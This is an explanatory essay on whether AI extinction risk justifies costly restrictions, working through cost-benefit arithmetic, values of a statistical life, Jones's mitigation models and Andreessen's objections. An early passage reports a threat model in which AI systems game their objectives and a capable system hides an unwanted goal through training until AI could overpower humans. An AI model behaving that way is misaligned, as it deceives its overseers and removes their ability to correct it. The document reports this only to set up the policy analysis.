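# Does a small risk of human extinction justify large economic losses from restricting AI?

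## The argument and what it needs to go through

Some researchers, company heads and politicians believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Most of them consider this possible rather than certain, often putting the probability at a few per cent over some decades. Others think the probability is far lower or refuse to give one. The policy dispute is about how much a society should give up to reduce this risk. One argument is that governments should restrict AI, or allow competing developers to agree on a slower pace, even if the economic losses are large and certain, because the death of everyone is so great a loss that even a small chance of it outweighs slower growth. Critics reply that nobody has shown the risk to be real, and that restrictions might not reduce it and would cost more than their supporters admit.

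The reasoning is a form of cost-benefit analysis, the method US agencies use to weigh, for example, a limit on air pollution against its price. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction, with probability p over some stated period.
2. A given measure would lower that probability by an amount Δp ("delta p").
3. Extinction would be a loss of enormous value, L.
4. The measure costs C.
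5. A society should adopt a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.
6. So it should adopt this one if Δp × L is greater than C.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, sketches one way the first premise could come true. Developers train AI systems to score well on some numerical measure of success, and systems have repeatedly found ways to do so that their designers never intended. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A far more capable system might end up with a goal its makers did not want, behave well during training, and hide that goal until AI systems together could defeat any human response. Shulman and Thornley also discuss nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and they call the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three.

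The fifth premise relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $10. Without the measure, society's expected loss from extinction is p × L. With it, that loss falls to (p − Δp) × L, but society also pays C. The expected net gain from the measure is therefore Δp × L − C. The total risk p cancels out and matters only because Δp cannot exceed it.

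### The whole risk and the part a measure removes

It is easy to miss that step and multiply the loss by the whole risk. This made no difference in an earlier version of the argument, which Richard Posner, an American judge, applied to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such fears, sets out his figures. The collider would yield $2.1 billion in research benefits and cost $1.7 billion, leaving a surplus of $400 million. Posner put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, and the cost of extinction at $500 trillion. The total risk is then about one in a million and the expected loss $500 million, which turns the surplus into a $100 million deficit. Leaving the collider switched off would have removed all of the risk it posed, so p and Δp were the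 same number.

The legal study criticizes Posner's inputs. He plucked the annual research gains "out of the air", and his value of $50,000 per human life rested on layers of assumption. The study offers $35,000 as an equally good guess. With that value and his other figures unchanged, the expected loss falls to $350 million and the collider has an expected net gain of $50 million.

Restricting AI may remove only part of the risk. A country that bans the training of powerful systems does not stop other countries from training them, and a rule that requires tests removes only the dangers that the tests catch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that nobody can halt AI development and estimates what society should pay to avoid the danger. It compares a future that carries the risk with one in which people give up a fixed share of consumption every year and the risk is gone. If the chance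 of catastrophe is about 1%, the estimate is at least 10% of consumption a year. That is the value of removing the entire risk, which nobody knows how to do. A programme that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth a good deal less, and the calculation does not show how much any actual programme would remove.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

To compare lives with dollars, we have to express L in money. Economists start from willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up for a given reduction in risk. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average there would be one fewer death among them. The $10 million is the value of a statistical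 life (VSL). It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Economists estimate such figures by surveying people or by looking at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and how much shoppers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), the federal government generally uses a VSL of $10 million, but agencies differ. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

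The figure has limits that matter for extinction. The EPA uses it for cuts in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. It doesn't apply to large cuts, because a person who earns $85,000 a year cannot pay $10 million to escape certain death. It also reflects what people now alive would pay, mostly for their own safety, so the loss of all later generations, whatever it is worth, has to be added.

### A worked example

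Suppose a restriction on AI costs 2% of GDP a year for ten years. US GDP per person is about $85,000, so each person loses $1,700 a year, or $17,000 over the decade. The break-even risk reduction is the Δp at which the benefit just equals that cost:

Δp × $10,000,000 = $17,000, so Δp = 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points.

If the extinction risk over the period is 1%, the restriction has to remove 17% of that risk for its benefits to match its cost. If the risk is 0.1%, the benefits cannot match the cost, because the restriction would have to remove more risk than exists. The choice of VSL changes these numbers but does not reverse the results. The table's $7 million figure is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley.

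| VSL | Break-even Δp | Share of a 10% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 0.24 points | 2.4% | 24% | more than all of it |
| $10 million | 0.17 points | 1.7% | 17% | more than all of it |
| $14.2 million | 0.12 points | 1.2% | 12% | more than all of it |

For all 330 million people in the United States, the cost is about $5.6 trillion. The example leaves out discounting, which counts a dollar in the future as worth less than a dollar today. At a 7% discount rate, the highest in Shulman and Thornley's calculations, the break-even figure at a $10 million VSL rises from 0.17 to about 0.23 percentage points, assuming the payments fall at the end of each year and the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. The 2% figure is also an assumption, because nobody has measured what a serious restriction on AI would cost. A restriction that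 slowed growth would leave people poorer even after the ten years were over.

The same arithmetic can make spending on safety seem well worth the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, but he notes that how much spending this justifies depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### A restriction can also raise the risk

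Δp may not be positive, because a restriction could delay AI that might help with other dangers people face in the meantime. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that safe and powerful systems could automate many of the precautions that prevent other catastrophes.

The relevant quantity is therefore the risk from all sources together. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time, and asks whether humanity would face less of it if superintelligent AI came sooner or later. ("Existential" is a little wider than extinction: it takes in a collapse from which humanity never recovers.)

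A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Shulman and Thornley cite, puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century, or about 0.3 percentage points a decade if spread evenly. Suppose, for illustration, that unrestricted AI would have halved this risk during the ten years of the restriction, through faster vaccines or earlier detection. The restriction would then forgo a 0.15-point reduction in pandemic risk. If it cut the risk from AI by 0.17 points, it would reduce total risk by only 0.02 points and fail the test by a wide margin. The loss would be smaller, and the restriction could pass the test, if it gave researchers time to make AI safe and the safe systems then helped against pandemics a few years late.

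### The measures and who pays for them

A restriction is a government rule that limits, licenses, delays or bans the development or use of a technology. People who say the risk justifies "action" on AI may mean a restriction or something much milder, and the costs differ greatly.

Government spending on research into keeping AI systems under control uses taxpayers' money but doesn't restrict anyone. Shulman and Thornley suppose that AI safety and governance work might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade, or about $30 per person. At a VSL of $10 million, that spending breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. The restriction in the worked example has to reduce the risk by more than 500 times as much to break even.

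Testing and licensing rules require a developer to show that a system meets some standard before training or releasing it. The developer pays for staff, tests and delay, then recovers what it can from customers. The EPA notes that the costs of regulation reach people more commonly through higher prices than through taxes. A fixed compliance cost is also a heavier burden for a start-up than for a company with billions in revenue.

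Limits on compute, the processing power used to train AI systems, first hurt the few firms that train the largest models and the companies that sell them chips and data centres. Users lose out later, when they don't get the better models those firms would have trained. A ban extends the loss to everyone who would have benefited from the technology. Shulman and Thornley, who favour much more spending on catastrophic risks, warn that very cautious regulation might deprive people alive today of cures for diseases.

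In a coordinated slowdown, AI developers or states agree to improve AI capabilities more slowly than they would under competition. When the parties are companies, this is a cartel, whatever their motives, because a cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output, prices or innovation. It is government-backed when the state permits or enforces it. In the United States it might need an antitrust exemption, a legal permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Such an agreement would distribute the economic losses more unusually than other restrictions would. Customers would get slower improvement and perhaps higher prices, while the companies might lose nothing, or even gain, since none of them would have to spend so heavily to keep up with the others.

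A benefit-cost test does not measure how gains and losses are distributed. As the EPA explains, a policy passes when the winners could in principle compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The people who pay and the people who gain need not live in the same country either. Extinction threatens everyone, so an American restriction that works would protect people abroad who had borne little of its cost. Shulman and Thornley therefore conclude that some measures too expensive for the United States alone would be worthwhile for a coalition of countries that shared the cost.

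### Andreessen's two charges

The best-known objection to restricting AI is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), a long response to prominent AI scientists who had begun to warn publicly of extinction. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

He first objected that the claim of risk is unscientific. AI, he wrote, is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It has no goals and is not alive, so he called it a category error to expect it to decide to kill humanity. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He said that believers in the risk offered little more in reply than that he could not prove it would not happen, and that on this basis they wanted measures ranging from a ban on AI development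 to airstrikes on data centres and even nuclear war.

Andreessen's second charge was that some supporters of AI regulation stood to profit from it. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which "Baptists" supported because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society and "bootleggers" supported because they sold illegal liquor. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation creates "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and from open-source software, whose code anyone can use. Economists call it regulatory capture when established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. As a precedent, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". By 2023, he wrote, those banks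 were much larger. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported a month later, he predicted that a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to be in the AI business at all.

The two charges are separate. Andreessen held that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are sincere and right, so a reader who takes the extinction risk seriously still has to answer the second charge.

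Other parts of the essay bear on Δp. In the full text, on the website of his firm, a16z, he argues that code is so easy to obtain that only a tyrannical world government could stop it from spreading. He would rather use AI to defend against hackers and biological weapons, and he names Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk. If he is right, a Western restriction would remove little danger and add some. He was still arguing against regulation in June 2026, when he warned in a conversation (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional and that regulation is among the causes.

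### Four disputed quantities

People argue most about the probability. Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. He multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it ends in such a catastrophe. Andreessen would not give a number.

The risk reduction gets less attention and has weaker support. Shulman and Thornley claim that about $400 billion of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. To support the lower figure, they imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judge it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the whole package and does not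 show what a licensing rule or a limit on compute would achieve.

The value of the loss from extinction depends on whose lives count and how much each is worth in dollars. Posner's figure of $50,000 per life is one two-hundredth of the usual value of a statistical life. At that figure, the restriction in the worked example would have to cut the risk of extinction by 34 percentage points to justify its cost. Placing a large enough value on future generations has the opposite effect and can make almost any cost look small.

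Finally, the cost of restricting AI depends on how much good it would have done. Andreessen thought that it might bring "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time", in which case 2% of GDP is much too low an estimate of the cost. Supporters of restriction cannot easily dismiss that possibility, because a system powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably also be powerful enough to make people much richer. Anyone who raises their estimate of p because they expect AI to be that powerful therefore has a reason to raise C as well.

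## Cost-benefit calculations that count only people alive today

The argument for spending heavily to prevent extinction can be made by counting only people alive today. Extinction would kill all of them, about 8 billion people, and governments already pay millions of dollars to prevent a single death. So we can ask how much a society that cares only about its present members should pay to reduce the risk.

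The judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), made two early attempts to price extinction. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, both used the value of a life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to prevent it. It was hard to leave future people out of such calculations, though. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny as an example of a shortcut they reject, which counts the future lives that a measure makes possible and then applies the cost thresholds that governments use for ordinary life-saving. They say a government that funded everything that passed this test would spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

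### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley count only near-term deaths, and they define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, not necessarily everyone. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war and get a total risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

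Their programme would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go towards defending against pandemics. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for biological defences, and they double that to cover ten. A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would add about $120 billion. Nuclear measures and AI safety would each receive up to $10 billion.

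They estimate the benefit on deliberately cautious assumptions:

1. The programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

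About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which exceeds the programme's cost even if nobody else is counted. With the 0.5-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a 3% discount rate and the Department of Transportation's central value of a statistical life for 2021, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. If the cautious version is changed only to use the department's current value of $14.2 million, its benefit rises from $646 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

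This is a strong case for the programme, but AI plays a small part in it. Only about 3% of the money goes to AI, for research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 somewhat less likely. Someone who thought AI posed no danger could therefore support nearly all of this spending.

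Shulman and Thornley give a political reason for leaving future generations out. If a government believed it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future people never to exist, it would have reason to accept extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers in risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build self-sufficient underground colonies, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund this. Voters would remove such a government. An ordinary cost-benefit test starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so the policies it supports seldom require much more of them than is in their own interest. US agencies have also had to apply such tests to major regulations since the Reagan administration.

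Shulman and Thornley think that little safety would be lost by adopting only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the best measures against extinction pass it and further measures tend to overlap with them. In their illustration, safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either one alone would reduce a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

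The claim about voters applies to a programme that costs each American about $120 a year, whereas the restriction in the previous section's worked example costs $1,700. That restriction might also pass a cost-benefit test if it removed enough risk, but Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't show that voters would tolerate it.

### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend to make AI safer if it is going to develop AI anyway. In his model, one representative person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, which economists call mitigation. After T years, AI kills this person with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life has value V.

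The person therefore chooses x to get the largest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, that comes from consumption now, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does the same good either way. A dollar of consumption adds u′(c) to utility. A dollar of mitigation lowers the probability of death by −δ′(x), and this is worth −δ′(x) × βV. The "first-order condition" sets the two equal:

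u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

If we multiply both sides by x, divide by u′(c) × c, and write s for the share of income that goes on mitigation, we get

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. So 1% more spending would turn a risk of 1% into 0.9999%. For the risk itself he takes 1%, well below the typical answer in the survey of AI researchers that he cites. The value of life comes from dividing $10 million by annual consumption per person in the United States, $56,000, which gives about 180. The product is

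0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and Jones concludes that it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on mitigation.

The elasticity of 0.01 is the weakest of the three numbers. The value of life comes from decades of studies of wages and purchases, and the risk at least comes from a survey, but no data support the elasticity. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who commented on the paper, put two question marks over this step in his slides (Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*).

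### What the equations give

For his main results, Jones replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can at most halve it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%, which is half of the possible reduction. The danger arrives after ten years, when a typical person who is 40 today would have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that value equals about 120 years of consumption.

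At these baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each uncertain quantity at random from a range. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of it from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. This average is easy to confuse with the 15.8% for one particular case, because Jones's conclusion puts "more than 8%" next to the baseline assumptions.

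Fewer than 2% of runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, so in this model it is nearly always right to spend a lot or nothing. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean there is a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile.

To find out when zero is the right answer, Jones looks at the first dollar. Let ξ (xi) be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and let WTP be the willingness to pay to eliminate all of it, measured in years of GDP. The best spending is zero when

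ξ × T × WTP < 1.

At baseline, removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of GDP. The left side of Jones's condition is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is only 0.1%, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 years of GDP, the left side falls to 0.3, and nobody should spend anything. Spending is also not worthwhile if the risk stays at 1% but mitigation is only a fifth as effective. Stanford GSB quotes Jones as saying in January 2026 that "Even if the probability is 1%, we're willing to take actions" that are economically large. By his own condition, this is true only if the actions work well enough.

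### The recommended sums look too large

The previous section's arithmetic raises a problem with these results. In the baseline case, money can remove at most half of a 1% risk. At $10 million per life, that is worth $50,000 to each person. But 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000. No one should pay $134,000 for something worth at most $50,000. (With consumption per person in place of GDP, the cost is about $88,000, which is still too much.)

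The other cases have the same problem. The last two columns of the table use GDP per person of $85,000 and a VSL of $10 million, without discounting.

| Case in Jones's model | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains | Total cost per person | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk, 10 years) | 15.8% | 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
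| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $173,000 | $38,000 |

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with one year's sacrifice, although the spending lasts ten years and its effect builds up over all ten. If we count all ten years of cost, the left side of his zero-spending condition falls from 3 to 0.3, and his baseline answer becomes zero spending. With his other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year.

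The 1.8% estimate has the same flaw. It amounts to about $1,000 per person a year, or $10,000 over a decade. Raising the ten-year total by 1% costs $100 and lowers the risk by one in a million, which is worth $10. The estimate is right if the spending lasts one year, but it falls to 0.18% of GDP a year if the spending lasts ten.

The correction does not make Jones's general point wrong. In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated the same results but ended with a more modest proposal, that it is "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion (about $300 per American). At $10 million per life, that spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1/340 of a 1% risk. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would have to remove about a twelfth of a 1% risk to break even.

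Whether any spending could do that is a separate question. Under Jones's baseline curve, even the $100 billion fails the cost-benefit test, because the curve is pessimistic and gives the first billion dollars almost the same effect per dollar as the next thousand billion. Real research programmes may begin with cheap and valuable work. If they do, there is a good case for spending the first $100 billion, but still not for spending 15.8% of GDP.

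### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones begins his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. He puts the mortality risk at roughly 0.3%. People responded by staying at home and closing businesses, which cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

The comparison suggests that a rich society will accept a painful loss of income to save lives, without any appeal to future generations. It also resembles a restriction on AI more closely than the rest of Jones's paper does, because the cost was lost output.

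But Americans gave up 4% of output and 1.3 million of them still died. The benefit of that sacrifice was the deaths it prevented, which the 0.3% mortality rate leaves out. To judge whether the sacrifice was worthwhile, we would need to know how many people would have died without it. The same confusion of the risk (p) with the reduction in risk (Δp) would make almost any restriction on AI look well worth its cost.

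Jones does not rely heavily on the analogy. He says the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

Lashkari adds that Covid-19 caused deaths people could count and had well-defined costs, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. The incentives were also different, because nobody can keep protection against extinction for themselves. In the pandemic, people who stayed at home protected mainly themselves, and a country that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, as the economist Judith Chevalier points out (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*).

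### From spending on safety to restricting AI

Jones models the money a society spends on mitigation, not the output it loses by restricting AI. In his equations, AI may make income grow fast, and spending on safety does not slow that growth. Anyone who uses his results to defend a restriction therefore has to add assumptions.

Applying these calculations to AI restrictions requires assuming that a dollar of lost output lowers the risk as much as a dollar spent on mitigation. This could understate the benefit of restrictions, because a limit on training runs might prevent a dangerous system from existing, which no research grant can guarantee. It could also overstate the benefit, because the limit might only move the training abroad.

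They also have to assume that the losses stop when the restriction does. Suppose a restriction costs 2% of GDP for ten years, and incomes then stay 2% lower for another 30 years. If we ignore discounting and economic growth, the cost per person rises from $17,000 to $68,000, and the break-even risk reduction rises from 0.17 to 0.68 percentage points. And they have to assume that the restriction does not delay life-extending medicines, a loss that Jones took into account in a 2024 paper.

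In practice, however, spending and restricting may be hard to separate. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, says that the only method known at the moment is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. He adds that this will not happen, because AI is worth too much. Jones lists "Slow down and invest in safety research?" among the possible strategies. He also suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, which would raise money for research and also make training more expensive.

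If Gans is right, supporters of restriction can fairly say that they are proposing the only kind of mitigation there is. But they then can't use Jones's estimate of the cost, because it assumes that safety measures don't affect growth. They can still use the break-even test, which applies to any measure as long as C includes all the lost output and someone can estimate Δp.

### Can the value of a statistical life measure extinction?

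Every figure so far depends on the VSL. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a study of disasters that kill a large part of the population, Martin and Pindyck (2020) call the VSL a local measure because it describes only small changes in risk. People with enough money might pay far more than it implies to escape a large risk of death. It also may not make sense when added up over a whole country. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, which is more than a century of US GDP and more than anyone could pay.

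Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life (VSL) anyway, arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small probability of death. The same argument works for AI when a measure reduces the risk only slightly. A reduction of 0.17 percentage points over a decade is less than 2 in 10,000 a year, well within the range for which the EPA uses its VSL. For each person, this is an ordinary safety improvement, regardless of how many others would die at the same moment.

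The reply fails for larger risks. Simple multiplication values the removal of a 10% risk at $1 million per person, or nearly 12 years of GDP per person. People cannot spend income they don't have, and each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. Jones's model allows for this because the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), rises as consumption falls. His simplified formula leaves out this effect and understates how quickly the returns to mitigation fall. It gives 40% of GDP in the baseline case, compared with 15.8% from the full equation. So a supporter of restriction who believes the risk is very high should not multiply it by $10 million and treat the result as a budget.

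Chevalier and Lashkari both question another assumption, that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the deaths. Most people who object to the sum think it is too low, because it leaves out the children and grandchildren who would never live. If they are right, the figure for people alive today is a minimum, and a restriction on AI that passes a cost-benefit test using that figure would also pass with a higher one. The objection is more serious if the public cares less about extinction than the sum implies, which Chevalier considers a real possibility.

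### What people pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier looked for evidence in what the United States has spent to protect against another extinction risk, asteroid impacts. An asteroid could destroy a city or, much less probably, civilization. The technology to deflect one exists, since NASA's DART mission hit a harmless asteroid in 2022 and changed its path.

She puts the yearly risk of an asteroid fatal to the United States, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American efforts have halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 lives on average in a population of 340 million. A generous estimate of the cost is about $3 billion. The United States therefore paid around $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend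 hardly anything.

If each life is valued at $750,000, the restriction in the worked example would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points to be worth its cost. Eliminating a 1% risk would therefore not be enough, and a 10% risk would have to fall by nearly a quarter.

There are good reasons not to use the figure that way. It is an average price, and people often pay less for safety than they think it is worth. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay more. Chevalier's calculation avoids this problem only by assuming constant returns, so that another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first $3 billion. If the next project would have achieved much less, the government might have stopped at $3 billion and still valued each life at $10 million. She acknowledges that worse returns would raise her estimate, as would the continuing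 cost of watching for asteroids. She still thinks spending would probably remain low by the usual standard.

Government budgets also depend on what politicians notice. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters may care a lot about extinction but find it hard to judge whether their government is spending enough on such a small risk. This is even harder to judge for AI, because nobody can track the danger with a telescope as they can with an asteroid.

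Despite her figure, she calls Jones's central conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the risk, seemingly "incontrovertible". Her evidence casts more doubt on whether governments will act on that conclusion than on the conclusion itself. If rich countries pay for research on AI safety, others can benefit without paying. If the United States restricts AI at its own expense, she warns, countries in greater need of quick economic gains may respond in ways that raise the risk again. This second problem applies much more to restriction than to spending, and it lowers both Δp and political support.

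### Several catastrophes at once

Even if a society values each life correctly, it can make bad decisions by assessing catastrophes one at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give the example of two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which will halve consumption. A society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, now and later.

With both disasters ahead, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one of them. Preventing each one costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But in this example, society does best by preventing exactly one. People who have already given up 35% are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more. The most they would give up to prevent both is 60%, not 80%.

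A second disaster can also make people willing to pay more to prevent the first. They would pay at most 33% if the first were the only one, but the second threatens to make them poorer, so whatever they can save from the first matters more to them. The existence of other threats, such as pandemics or nuclear war, is therefore not enough to make AI less worth worrying about. But other risks of death can make people less willing to pay to reduce the risk from AI, because a person who may die in a pandemic has a shorter expected life to lose. Jones says his model could include such risks through the discount factor, and expects that they would not change his results much if they are small.

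Martin and Pindyck then apply their method to seven threats, including a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. They warn that several of their numbers are speculative. Under one assumption about how much people dislike risk, the best policy prevents five of the seven and leaves out earthquakes and climate change. If people are assumed to dislike risk more, the best policy includes climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, even though preventing any one of those three would be worth the cost on its own.

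Martin and Pindyck's list of seven projects does not include AI, but a costly restriction on AI would belong there. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs roughly 0.14% of GDP a year, which is too little for the problem to matter much. The seven projects cost between 1% and 4% of consumption a year, permanently, and a restriction that costs 2% of GDP for as long as it lasts is in that range. It would have to be worth its cost after society had paid for its other defences. Of the seven, the virus project, at 2% of consumption, has the largest estimated benefit on either assumption.

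## Economic models in which restriction also gives up benefits

So far, the cost of restricting AI has been treated as a fixed share of GDP. But a restriction might also give up decades of fast growth and treatments that would have kept people alive. Jones studied these losses before he wrote about safety spending, in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

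The paper contains two models. In the annual-risk model, AI may kill everyone in any year that people use it, and they decide when to stop. In the one-time-risk model, all the danger comes when people adopt AI, and they decide whether to adopt it at all. Both models give a maximum acceptable risk of extinction, and the numbers are similar enough to be easily confused.

### Choosing when to stop

In the annual-risk model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ (delta) a year. After T years of use, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The best T is the one that gives the largest value of

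e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

Using AI for one more year raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c). It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c), because Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. People should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, so that g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), or

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and he takes consumption per person to be about $40,000. For the right side, he assumes growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1% a year, a ratio of 10, though he says the risk figure is "completely made up". With these numbers, people should use AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

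How rich that is depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the standard utility function, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3.

With γ at 1 (log utility), the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10. This takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. With γ at 2, the value is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, people should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

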